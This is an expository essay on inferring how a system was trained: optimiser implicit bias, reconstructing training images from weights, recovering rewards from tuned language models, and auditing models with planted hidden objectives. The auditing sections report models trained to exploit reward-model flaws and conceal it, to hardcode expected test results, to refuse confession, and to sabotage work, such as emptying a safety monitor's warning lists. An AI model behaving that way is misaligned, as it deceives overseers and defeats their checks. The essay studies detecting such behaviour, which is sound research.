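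A trained network's failure to develop grids is poor evidence that selection did not favour path integration. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from different networks than development does and may tend towards different solutions among those that perform equally well, a tendency called implicit bias. If a network does develop grids, the training method rather than the task may have produced them. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete expect more agreement in what a whole population of neurons represents than in the firing of single cells. For example, any system that finds ripe apples in photographs needs some representation of round red objects, but many arrangements of neurons could provide it.

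Tests in unfamiliar spaces might help separate what evolution fixed from what learning adjusts. Normative theories almost always predict regular, densely packed lattices in three dimensions, but grid cells recorded in three-dimensional spaces appear to have irregularly scattered firing fields. Selection may have shaped the circuit for movement over surfaces, without learning re-optimising it for volumes, or the theories may be wrong about the objective. In large flat environments, irregular grids sometimes become more regular with experience, so learning probably accounts for at least part of the pattern.

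## A trained classifier, its data and its optimiser

Implicit bias is an optimiser's tendency to favour some solutions over others that score equally well. It is a problem for DragonGod's assumption that two processes are identical if they share an objective, a configuration space and an optimisation power. One equation with two unknowns is enough to test that assumption.

### One objective, three artifacts

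Suppose we look for numbers a and b such that a + 2b = 5 by minimising the squared error, (a + 2b − 5)². Infinitely many pairs have zero error. We start from a = b = 0, where the slope of the error is twice as steep for b as for a, and try three methods with small steps.

- Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to its slope, so b always moves twice as far as a. It reaches (1, 2).
- Descent on the steepest coordinate changes only the number with the steeper slope, which is always b. It reaches (0, 2.5).
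- Sign descent changes both numbers by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the error. It reaches (5/3, 5/3).

All three results tie for first place, so they have the same optimisation power. The objective and the configuration space are also the same, yet the artifacts differ, so the assumption is false.

Each method finds the zero-error solution that is smallest by a measure of its own.

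| Method | Artifact | Quantity it keeps smallest | Equations that fit, if we know the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | a² + b² | only a + 2b = 5 and its multiples |
| Steepest coordinate | (0, 2.5) | size of a plus size of b | any that (0, 2.5) solves, if b has the larger coefficient |
| Sign descent | (5/3, 5/3) | the larger of the two sizes | any that (5/3, 5/3) solves, if both coefficients have the same sign |

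The last column shows that implicit bias can also help an observer. If we know only that (1, 2) has zero error, the equation could be a + 2b = 5, a + b = 3 or any of infinitely many others. If we also know that gradient descent produced it from a start at zero, we can recover the equation, because gradient descent moves only along the direction of the coefficients. But if we make the same inference from (5/3, 5/3), which sign descent produced, we wrongly conclude that the equation was a + b = 10/3.

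We also need to know the starting point. From (2, 0), gradient descent reaches (2.6, 1.2). *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) explains that for linear models with this kind of error, gradient descent ends at the zero-error solution closest to its start. The step size makes no difference as long as the method converges.

We can't always save the assumption by counting the bias as a second objective. That works here, because gradient descent from zero can be described as minimising the error first and a² + b² second. But Gunasekar and colleagues found that it fails for some other methods once there are several equations. They gave a relative of gradient descent two equations in three unknowns, and its end point depended on the step size. Even with infinitesimal steps, the method did not reach the solution that was smallest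 by its own measure. For neural networks trained on squared error, *Watch Your Step* (2026) cites impossibility results by Vardi and Shamir.

### Maximum margins

A linear classifier multiplies each number in an input x by a weight from a list w and adds the results. It predicts + if the total, w·x, is positive and − if it is negative. Engineers usually train it on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−q)), where q is w·x for examples labelled + and −w·x for those labelled −, so q is positive when the prediction is correct.

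The data are separable if some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. Doubling such weights always reduces the loss, so no finite weights minimise it, and they grow as long as training continues. Only their direction affects the predicted labels. When there are more input dimensions than examples, infinitely many directions label the training data correctly, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out, and some work much better on new data than others.

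*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest margin, the distance from the boundary between the labels to the nearest training example. The starting weights don't affect this direction, unlike in the equation above.

The reason is that once q is large, an example's influence on the next step is proportional to e^(−q). An example with q = 10 has about 22,000 times as much influence as one with q = 20. The examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, therefore determine the final direction. The loss falls as 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but for almost all data sets the gap between the current direction and the final one shrinks only as 1/log t. After a million steps, the gap is still about half what it was after a thousand, so any real classifier stops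 short of the limit.

For the closely related exponential loss, Gunasekar and colleagues proved that each steepest descent method maximises a margin based on its own measure of size. Suppose the only training example is (1, 2), labelled +. The methods from the equation then approach the directions (1, 2), (0, 1) and (1, 1), respectively. All three resulting classifiers label the example correctly, but the one from sign descent labels the new point (3, −2) as +, while the other two label it −.

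Most large networks are trained with Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradient. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proved that Adam tends towards the same kind of margin as sign descent, while a newer optimiser, Muon, tends towards one based on whole matrices of weights. The proofs require a learning rate that falls over time and leave out the small constant that Adam normally adds to avoid dividing by zero. An earlier analysis that kept the constant found that Adam tends towards the same margin as ordinary gradient descent, because the constant eventually outweighs the shrinking gradients.

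*Watch Your Step* argues that Adam's bias depends on the learning rate schedule, and *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) examines when Muon loses its bias. An observer may therefore need to know the optimiser's settings as well as its name.

### The stationarity condition

The result for gradient descent extends to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies every output by a fixed power of that number. For example, doubling the weights of a network with three layers of weights and no bias terms multiplies its output by eight. Lyu and Li (2019) showed in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* that, in training with the logistic loss, a smoothed version of the margin keeps growing once the loss falls below a certain threshold. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* that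 the weights settle on a single direction.

In the limit of very small steps, that direction is a stationary point of the margin problem. This means that it satisfies the conditions a best solution would satisfy, although it may not have the largest possible margin. If we scale the weights so that the smallest q is 1, the main condition is

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ).

Here θ is the list of the network's weights, xᵢ is a training example and yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1. Φ(θ; xᵢ) is the network's output for that example, and the gradient ∇Φ is the rate at which the output changes with each weight. The coefficient λᵢ is never negative, and it is zero unless the example is on the margin, with q = 1. The trained network's weights are therefore a weighted sum of gradients at the training examples.

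For a linear classifier, the gradient is the example itself, so the condition becomes w = Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ. This is why we could read the coefficients of a + 2b = 5 from (1, 2). For a larger network, we usually know the loss function, and the unknown part of the objective is the data set. If the condition had only one solution, we could recover the data set from the weights.

### Recovering training images

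In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) tried to solve the condition for the data. They knew the network and its weights but treated the examples and their coefficients as unknown. They began with at least twice as many random inputs as training examples, and gave one label to half of the inputs and the other label to the rest. They then adjusted the inputs and coefficients to minimise the squared difference between the two sides of the condition, with a penalty for negative coefficients. For images, they added a penalty for pixel values outside the allowed range.

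They first tested this on 20 points on a circle, with alternating labels. Starting from 100 random points, with no penalty on the points' range, they recovered all 20 original points with a little noise.

The main experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. One learned to separate animals from vehicles in 500 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, and another learned to separate odd from even digits in 500 handwritten examples from MNIST. After a million passes through the data, the networks classified every training image correctly. On new images, the animal and vehicle network was right 77.6% of the time and the digit network 88.0%.

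Each photograph has 3,072 colour values, so the first network has about 4.1 million weights, each of which supplies one equation. The unknowns in the search were the colour values of 1,000 candidate images and one coefficient per image, about 3.1 million in total. The search recovered dozens of training images that closely resemble the originals, apart from some noise. The good reconstructions were of examples on the margin, as the theory predicts. Recovery became harder as the training set grew. The method also worked for a network with added constants in every hidden layer, which is not homogeneous, so it may apply more widely than the theorem.

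This is strong evidence that the weights contain information about particular images, because random candidates would almost never match a photograph so closely. But Haim and colleagues ran the search 100 times and picked the best of 100,000 candidates by comparing them with the real training images, which an observer with only the network can't do.

*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes, to other loss functions and to training with weight decay, which penalises large weights. Later work applied the method to transfer learning, in which a new classifier builds on an existing network. *ImpMIA* (2025) notes that all these reconstructions involved at most a few thousand examples and mostly simple networks. It uses the condition for the easier task of deciding which items in a given pool belonged to the training set.

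### Data sets that share the same weights

Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee a single solution, and Haim and colleagues acknowledged that they could not explain why their search found the real images. A linear classifier shows the problem. Take the examples (1, 0), labelled +, and (−1, 0), labelled −. With both coefficients equal to 1/2, the condition gives

w = ½(1, 0) − ½(−1, 0) = (1, 0).

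Now replace the examples with (1, 5) and (−1, 5) and keep the labels:

w = ½(1, 5) − ½(−1, 5) = (1, 0).

The fives cancel, as would any other number in their place. In both data sets every example is on the margin, and (1, 0) is the maximum-margin direction. The two data sets are equivalent objectives for gradient descent, even though the second pair can be arbitrarily far from the first.

Networks with curved activation functions can reveal more. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks in which each neuron raises its input to a fixed power. With the first power, which makes the network linear, the condition determines only the sum Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ. With squares, it determines only a matrix of sums of products. With cubes or higher powers, it almost always determines every example on the margin, provided the examples are linearly independent unit vectors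 and the network has enough neurons.

This is an artifact theorem, with a unique answer within a stated class. For a cubic activation function and inputs with d values, the proof needs at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons, which is about 4.7 million for the colour photographs. Haim and colleagues used 1,000 neurons per layer and a different activation function, so the theorem doesn't explain their success.

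*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) studies networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the kind that Haim and colleagues used. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. In a two-layer network, if two inputs activate the same neurons, the gradient at a point between them is the corresponding weighted average of their gradients. We can therefore merge two such examples with the same label into one without violating the condition. We can also split an example into two on opposite sides of it, as long as they activate the same neurons and receive the same label.

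The data determine how far apart the halves can be. Suppose that one corner pixel is black, with a value of zero, in every training digit. At a stationary point, the first layer gives that pixel no weight, so changing it has no effect on the neurons. We can replace a digit with two copies, with the corner pixel set to 1,000 in one and −1,000 in the other, and the condition still holds. Refael and colleagues proved that whenever the examples leave some direction of the input space unused, data sets arbitrarily far from the real one satisfy the condition, with every example on the margin. If the data only come close to leaving a direction unused, the theorem still allows some splitting, but over a limited distance.

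No real image has a pixel value of −1,000, so anyone who knows that the data are images can reject those copies. Refael and colleagues tested how much the method depends on such knowledge. They trained a network on 500 random points in 784 dimensions, all at distance 1 from the origin, and started the search at various distances. The condition held about equally well at the end of every run, but the recovered points were further from the training points when the search had started at the wrong distance.

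They also added a constant to every pixel in the CIFAR training images and ran the search without correcting for it. With a shift of 0.5, the results vaguely resembled some training images and often looked like averages of several. With a shift of 5, the method failed completely.

Knowing the range of pixel values excludes most of the rival objectives, as the limit on the coefficients did for the square root of 2. We can reasonably assume this range for a classifier known to work on photographs. We would have much less information if we didn't know what kind of input a network was built for, though Refael and colleagues leave open whether an observer could learn the range from the network itself.

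The two groups seem to disagree about whether longer training makes reconstruction easier. Haim and colleagues obtained better reconstructions from networks that had trained for longer, while Refael and colleagues argue that such networks are harder to attack, because examples can be split further as the weights approach a stationary point. Both could be right, because a more exact condition should help the search when there is a good guess about the range of the data, but allows more distant data sets to fit when there isn't.

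### Records of training

The final weights are the sum of the starting weights and all the training steps, and very different steps can have the same sum. For example, gradient descent on a + b = 10/3 and sign descent on a + 2b = 5 both travel along the same straight line and end at (5/3, 5/3). Gradient descent slows down as the error shrinks, whereas sign descent moves by a constant amount at each step, so a few intermediate values of a and b are enough to identify the method.

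Early steps also contain information about examples that don't affect the final direction. When a linear classifier starts from zero, every example has the same influence on the first step, and examples far from the boundary lose their influence only later. Shen and colleagues cite a proof by Loo and others that, for very wide networks whose weights barely move, knowing just the starting weights is enough to recover the whole training set, including examples off the margin. Refael and colleagues consider that setting somewhat unrealistic.

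Neuroscientists have a related problem, as they don't know what rule a brain uses to change its connections. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) tested whether one could infer the rule from measurements. They ran 1,056 training experiments on artificial networks, using four rules: gradient descent with momentum, Adam, feedback alignment and information alignment. The last two don't require errors to travel back through exact copies of the forward connections, a feature of standard training that seems biologically implausible.

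Throughout training, they recorded summary statistics of each layer, such as the average and spread of its weights and the strength of its activity. They then trained other programs to identify the rule from these records. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, but the best program rarely confused any two rules. It did almost as well on architectures that were not in its training data. Its accuracy fell most when it was trained on networks that had learned from labelled images and tested on networks that had learned without labels. When the programs made mistakes, they tended to confuse gradient descent with Adam, which use the same gradients and differ mainly in the size of their steps.

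Averaging each statistic over all of training generally made the rules harder to identify, although averages of the weights remained fairly informative. A few measurements spaced 25 passes through the data apart worked as well as many measurements close together. A program that had seen measurements from only one third of training did worse on the other thirds. Weights were good evidence only when the measurements had little noise, while activity remained useful even when the measurements were noisy and came from a few hundred neurons. However, Nayebi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the average activity of adult monkeys' visual neurons was not enough to separate many kinds of rule.

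*Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) uses the change in activity between early and late trials to distinguish supervised learning, which follows an error signal, from reinforcement learning. In simulations, the test was reliable when the connections assumed to carry errors back differed enough from the true output connections.

These tests compare a short list of rules, and a brain may use one that is not on it. They also identify the optimiser rather than the objective, but we need to know the optimiser before we can use its bias to infer the objective.

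Even a complete record of training may not be enough to distinguish two data sets. A linear classifier trained from zero takes the same steps on (1, 0) and (−1, 0) as on (1, 5) and (−1, 5), because the fives cancel at every step. To tell these data sets apart, we would have to train again from a different start. If we start from (0, 0.1), the runs differ from the first step, because the second weight stays at 0.1 with the first data set and falls with the second.

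## A language model with a hidden training objective

Developers usually build a chatbot by training a network to predict text, then tuning it to give answers that earn a high reward. If we have the network from before and after tuning, we can in ideal conditions use the probabilities that each version assigns to an answer to calculate its reward, apart from one term. Auditors seldom have those conditions, so they question the model, inspect its internal activity and search its training data. They test these methods on models in which other researchers have planted an objective.

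### A reward from two sets of probabilities

For any prompt x, a language model gives each possible answer y a probability π(y|x). To tune it, developers often train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its score r(x, y) as the reward. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, so developers also penalise the language model for drifting away from its starting point, the reference model π_ref. They maximise

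E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref),

where E is the average over the tuned model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the same answers, and the positive number β sets the size of the penalty.

The best possible model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), then divides by their new total, Z(x), so that they add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged this known result to express the reward in terms of the two models:

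r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

They used the formula to tune models on people's preferences without training a separate reward model, but it also solves the inverse problem.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the tuned model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and β is 0.1. Tuning has tripled A's probability and halved B's. Apart from the prompt term, which is the same for both, A's reward is 0.1 × log 3, or about 0.11, and B's is 0.1 × log ½, or about −0.07. A's reward is therefore about 0.18 higher than B's.

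We still don't know the prompt term, because adding 5 to the reward for every answer to a prompt changes Z(x) but not the best model. Rafailov and colleagues show that any two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimum. We can therefore compare the rewards for two answers to the same question, but we can't tell whether rewards were generally higher for questions about cooking than about medicine.

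As with a noisy agent, we can infer from the probabilities how much better one answer is than another. The formula is the one-step case of Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's formula for such an agent, with a reference model in place of pure randomness. Sella and Hirsh (2005) gave a matching formula in population genetics, which is described in *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations*. In their formula, log fitness corresponds to the reward, the mutation process to the reference model, and population size to 1/β.

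### What the formula needs

To use the formula, we need to know the reference model and β, and training must have reached the optimum. The example with two answers shows what happens if we are wrong about one of these.

| What goes wrong | Inferred reward of A minus that of B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.18 |
| We take β to be 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Training stopped early, at 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.10 |
| We take the reference to be 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
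| We take the reference to be 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.04 |

A wrong β does the least harm, because it scales all differences by the same factor and leaves their order intact. Stopping early is worse, since training may have come closer to the optimum on some prompts than on others. With the wrong reference model, we may even conclude that the reward favoured B.

Developers also tune models in several stages, each with its own reward. If we compare the final model with the original text predictor, the formula gives the sum of the rewards, each divided by its own β. We can't separate the rewards unless we have the models from the intermediate stages.

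The formula can't show that a reward shaped the model, because any two models that give every answer some probability satisfy it for some reward. If an engineer had tuned the network to imitate a novelist, or had added noise to its weights, the formula would still produce a reward for which the result was optimal. We met the same problem with controllers, where every linear law minimises some cost function with cross terms. The formula also gives one number per answer, whereas an auditor wants a short description, such as "flattering answers scored higher".

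### Inferring rewards from samples

The method in *IR³* (2026) needs only samples of answers, not their probabilities. It trains a separate network to pick out the tuned model's answer from a set whose other answers all come from the baseline model. Suppose one model in our example produced A and the other produced B. The odds that A came from the tuned model are 0.6 × 0.8 to 0.4 × 0.2, or 6 to 1. Multiplying log 6 by β gives 0.18 again, so a network that does this task optimally has learned the log-ratio.

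In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested reward inference on two small language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They tuned the models with a reward for avoiding toxic text, then looked for a reward that scored the tuned model's answers above those of the original. The inferred rewards classified text as toxic or harmless with accuracies of 84.15% and 88.52%, though the abstract gives a maximum of 85%. Models tuned with the inferred rewards did about as well as, or better than, the originals on toxicity tests.

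These figures overstate what an auditor could learn. Joselowitz and colleagues selected harmless answers from the tuned model and toxic answers from the original, so they had already built the relevant difference into the data. They also report that the inferred reward predicted the toxicity labels slightly better than the true reward did, which is useful for filtering toxic text but means that the two rewards differ. In a simpler demonstration with sentences such as "The {entity} is {adjective}", the rank correlation between the inferred and the true reward was only 0.40.

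Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) use the same mathematics in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but they infer rewards from human text to train better models rather than to find out how an existing model was trained.

### Signal, goal and habits

*Risks from Learned Optimization* distinguishes three objectives. For a language model, the base objective corresponds roughly to the training signal (the reward or loss), the mesa-objective to the learned goal, if the model has one, and the behavioural objective to the model's habits.

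The log-ratio formula concerns the training signal. If two models assign the same probabilities, the formula gives the same result for both, even if one pursues high reward and the other has only picked up the rewarded habits.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks and co-authors tried to distinguish a learned goal from learned habits. They first trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, meaning features of an answer that supposedly earn it an undeserved high score. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

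| Target | In this model | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | rewards for exploiting some of the flaws | training records, or a comparison with the reference model |
| Learned goal | high scores from reward models, whatever they favour | behaviour in situations that training did not reward |
| Habits | for example, recommending bottled water too often | ordinary conversations |

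Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Marks and co-authors had trained it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered the objective. Their methods included prompts designed to expose the objective, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model, failed to discover the objective.

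Too little access is the obvious explanation for the fourth team's failure, but one team is weak evidence. It is also hard to say how much the other three inferred from the model itself, because the training data contained the documents about reward models, and a good search could find the objective stated almost in plain words. Only the fourth team had to rely entirely on the model's behaviour.

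### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, the AI company Anthropic replaced them with language models. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator that can chat with the audited model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. In one run, the internal activity suggested that the audited model recommended bottled water too often, and the investigator then confirmed this in conversation.

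The investigator discovered the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning, which supports the explanation that the fourth human team failed because it lacked access. The researchers had used this game while developing the investigator, so these rates may overstate how well it would do on other models.

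Two other agents had easier tasks. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had already named, and its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The other held hundreds of conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review the transcripts.

Testing a method on a single model with a hidden objective can't show whether the method works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as flattering the user, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods,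 which gives four versions of each behaviour.

The investigator could make ten guesses about each model, and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. This tool uses an auxiliary model to write the openings of many varied texts, which the target model then continues without the usual chat format.

Ten guesses is generous, because an auditor who had the list of 14 behaviours could name any ten without looking at the model and include the right one 71% of the time, more often than the investigator succeeded with its best tool. The investigator didn't have the list, so much of its difficulty lay in thinking of the right hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues make the same point with a model trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Sparse autoencoders revealed internal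 patterns related to the format of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

How the objective was planted mattered at least as much as the tool. On models trained with invented documents, the best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs. Such a model may produce text like its training documents when given raw text to continue, so the tool partly recovers training data rather than inferring an objective from behaviour. Models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession were the hardest to audit. For these models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

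The method used to plant a behaviour sometimes helped reveal it. One model praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed it but treated other people normally, and ordinary questions rarely revealed this. Marks and co-authors had introduced a technique in which the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. An automated version of this technique made the model invent users who claimed to work at Anthropic. That clue led the investigator to the right answer in 14 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 15 of 16 on another.

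### Telling saboteurs from harmless models

In these tests, the auditor knows that every model has something to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, also included two harmless models. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. When one of them had to repair a crashing safety monitor, for example, it emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs. An auditor then had two hours to classify all five models, with the help of transcripts from an automated agent.

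The auditor classified all five correctly, which coin tosses would do one time in 32. The agent's own report and average scores revealed only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but that evidence was lost in summaries of thousands of conversations, many of which showed unrelated misbehaviour.

This is a good result, but the auditor had to decide only whether each model was a saboteur, not work out an unknown objective. Treutlein and colleagues stress that they had not trained the saboteurs to hide. One saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

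### Training a model to report what it learned

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) learn from examples how to infer a language model's training objective from the model itself. They make hundreds of copies of one base model and train a known behaviour into each. They then train a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that each copy describes its own behaviour when the adapter is attached. Finally, they attach the adapter to a new copy to discover that copy's behaviour. Nayebi and colleagues similarly trained programs to recognise learning rules from examples.

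With the adapter, AuditBench's investigator succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the adapter's lead may be very small. The adapter also worked on behaviours quite unlike those in its training. For nine models secretly trained to answer harmful requests written in code, it led to a correct description in 57.8% of attempts. The descriptions said that these models complied with harmful requests, but never mentioned the code.

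In December 2025, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced an open-source replica of the model from the March 2025 game. Like the original, the replica had learned about 52 flaws in reward models. Shenoy and colleagues asked it 100 general questions about itself, with and without the adapter. Its answers revealed two of the 52 corresponding habits without the adapter and 16 with it, including one that nobody had directly trained into the replica. But they never revealed its goal of scoring well with reward models.

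An auditor with those 16 confessions would know much about what the model does, but not what its habits have in common. Shenoy and colleagues note that the adapter had learned to report only one behaviour per model, so a different adapter might do better. The replica may also have no separate representation of the general goal for an adapter to report. The one habit that training did not directly instil is some evidence for such a goal, but the model could have picked up that habit from the documents.

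### Traces of next-word prediction

Most of a language model's training has a known objective, which is to predict the next word. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked what traces this objective should leave in a model, and then looked for them. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text from the internet would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant, such as decoding a cipher.

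In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but 13% when it was unlikely. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

The frequency of the task mattered too. A shift of 13 letters is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence shifted by 13 letters, but when McCoy and colleagues shifted the same sentence by 12, it replied, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The reply is wrong, but it is fluent English and somewhat resembles the original, as we would expect from a system trained to produce likely text.

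Better performance on likely sentences is the weaker evidence for an objective, because many systems would show it. A person who is unsure about a few letters, for example, also fills them in with a plausible word. It is harder to think of an objective unrelated to internet text that would make a shift of 13 easier than a shift of 12, because the two are equally simple to carry out. The difference between the shifts is therefore stronger evidence about the problem class, the texts over which training measured performance.

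A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, which OpenAI had also trained by reinforcement learning to solve reasoning problems. They found that o1 was much better overall but still had the same weakness. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The effect of task frequency was weaker. On the original sorting test, o1 was about as good at reverse alphabetical order as at normal order, but it did noticeably worse on reverse order when all the words began with *i*. It also wrote more hidden reasoning before giving an unlikely answer.

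The log-ratio formula suggests one way such traces could survive tuning, even if training reaches the optimum. Suppose β is 0.1 and the correct answer earns 0.5 more reward than a wrong one. If the reference model gave each answer a probability of 50%, the tuned model gives the correct one 99%. If the reference model gave the correct answer 1%, the tuned model gives it only 60%, although the rewards are the same. We don't know whether OpenAI trained o1 with a penalty of this kind. McCoy and colleagues suggest that likely text may have an advantage both when o1 writes its reasoning and when it chooses between lines of reasoning. They conclude that we have to consider every kind of optimisation applied to a system.

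Like the grid-cell experiments, these tests start from a known objective, but they show that later training does not always erase the evidence of earlier training.

### Objectives nobody planted

Auditing games use planted objectives so that researchers know the right answer. A planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, because someone had to write it down before training, so it has a short description. Training on a narrow task also changes only a small, interpretable part of a network's internal representations, according to earlier work that Sheshadri and colleagues cite. They warn that behaviours that emerge more diffusely may be harder to audit.

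Shenoy and colleagues tested one of these differences. For each of two AuditBench models, they trained a new adapter on copies of the model, so the planted behaviour was already present in the starting model. The adapter reported the behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added afterwards. An unplanted objective may well date from early in training, before any version an auditor would use as a reference, but it is encouraging that the rates did not fall to zero.

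In one respect, planted objectives may be harder to find than accidental ones, because AuditBench trained its models specifically to resist the kinds of question auditors ask. A model that picks up an odd objective by accident may have had no such training and may reveal the objective as soon as someone asks the right question. But a very capable model with a reason to hide its goal could be harder to audit than any model in AuditBench. The success rates therefore can't serve as a lower or an upper bound for unplanted objectives.

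Auditors have found some behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic's agent for parallel conversations found the "spiritual bliss" state of its Claude 4 models, in which long conversations drift towards spiritual themes. This is good evidence that the methods also work on unplanted habits, but it doesn't show which part of training caused this one or how many others the agent missed. AuditBench counts such discoveries as failures, so an investigator that reports one of the base model's own quirks gets no credit.

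A fairer test would be to train a model on a flawed reward without choosing what it should learn, and ask auditors who haven't seen the reward to describe that reward. The researchers could check the descriptions against their training records. Those records wouldn't show whether the model had also learned a goal of its own, so the researchers would have to judge any claim that it had by how well the claim predicted the model's behaviour in new situations.

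## A general agent and the range of tasks that selected it

Language models can do many tasks that their developers never planned for. With such a versatile system, we may care less about the exact objective it was optimised for than about how broad that objective was. DragonGod suggested looking for artifact theorems about general intelligence. These would let us infer whether the optimisation process must have measured performance on many tasks, or whether a narrow objective could have produced the same system.

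Nobody appears to have proved a theorem for inferring, from a general agent, the range of tasks that selected it. The closest results go in the opposite direction and show that an agent that performs well over certain ranges of tasks must have learned a model of its environment.

### Regret and the range of goals

Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, express it as a share of the best achievable chance of success. If the best possible agent reaches a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with regret 0.1 reaches it with probability 0.72. An agent that succeeds one time in a hundred has zero regret if no agent could do better.

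The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, now, at the next step or eventually. A more complex goal can be a sequence of these sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one;
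- the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and never change;
- the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other;
- its policy involves no randomness;
- its regret is at most δ, a number below 1, on every goal up to depth n.

Under these assumptions, an observer can estimate every transition probability from the policy alone. The observer knows the goals and infers the environment, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from a known environment.

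### Reading a probability from a bet

Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability 0.7 on each push. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a green button and then see the door open at most r times in ten pushes, or press a red button and then see it open more than r times in ten pushes. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its choice of button is a bet on whether the door will open more than r times.

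| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than r |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than r |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most r |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most r |

An observer who doesn't know the probability can estimate it from the button the robot's policy selects for each r. An optimal robot switches from red to green at r = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7, but it would switch at the same r for any probability between about 0.645 and 0.741.

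The observer repeats this for every state, action and possible next state. Only the first action matters each time, so the observer doesn't have to watch the robot push any doors. The agent is assumed to be able to get from any state to any other, so it can always return for another try. Its chance of winning then depends only on the transition in question.

### How accurate the recovered model is

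If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

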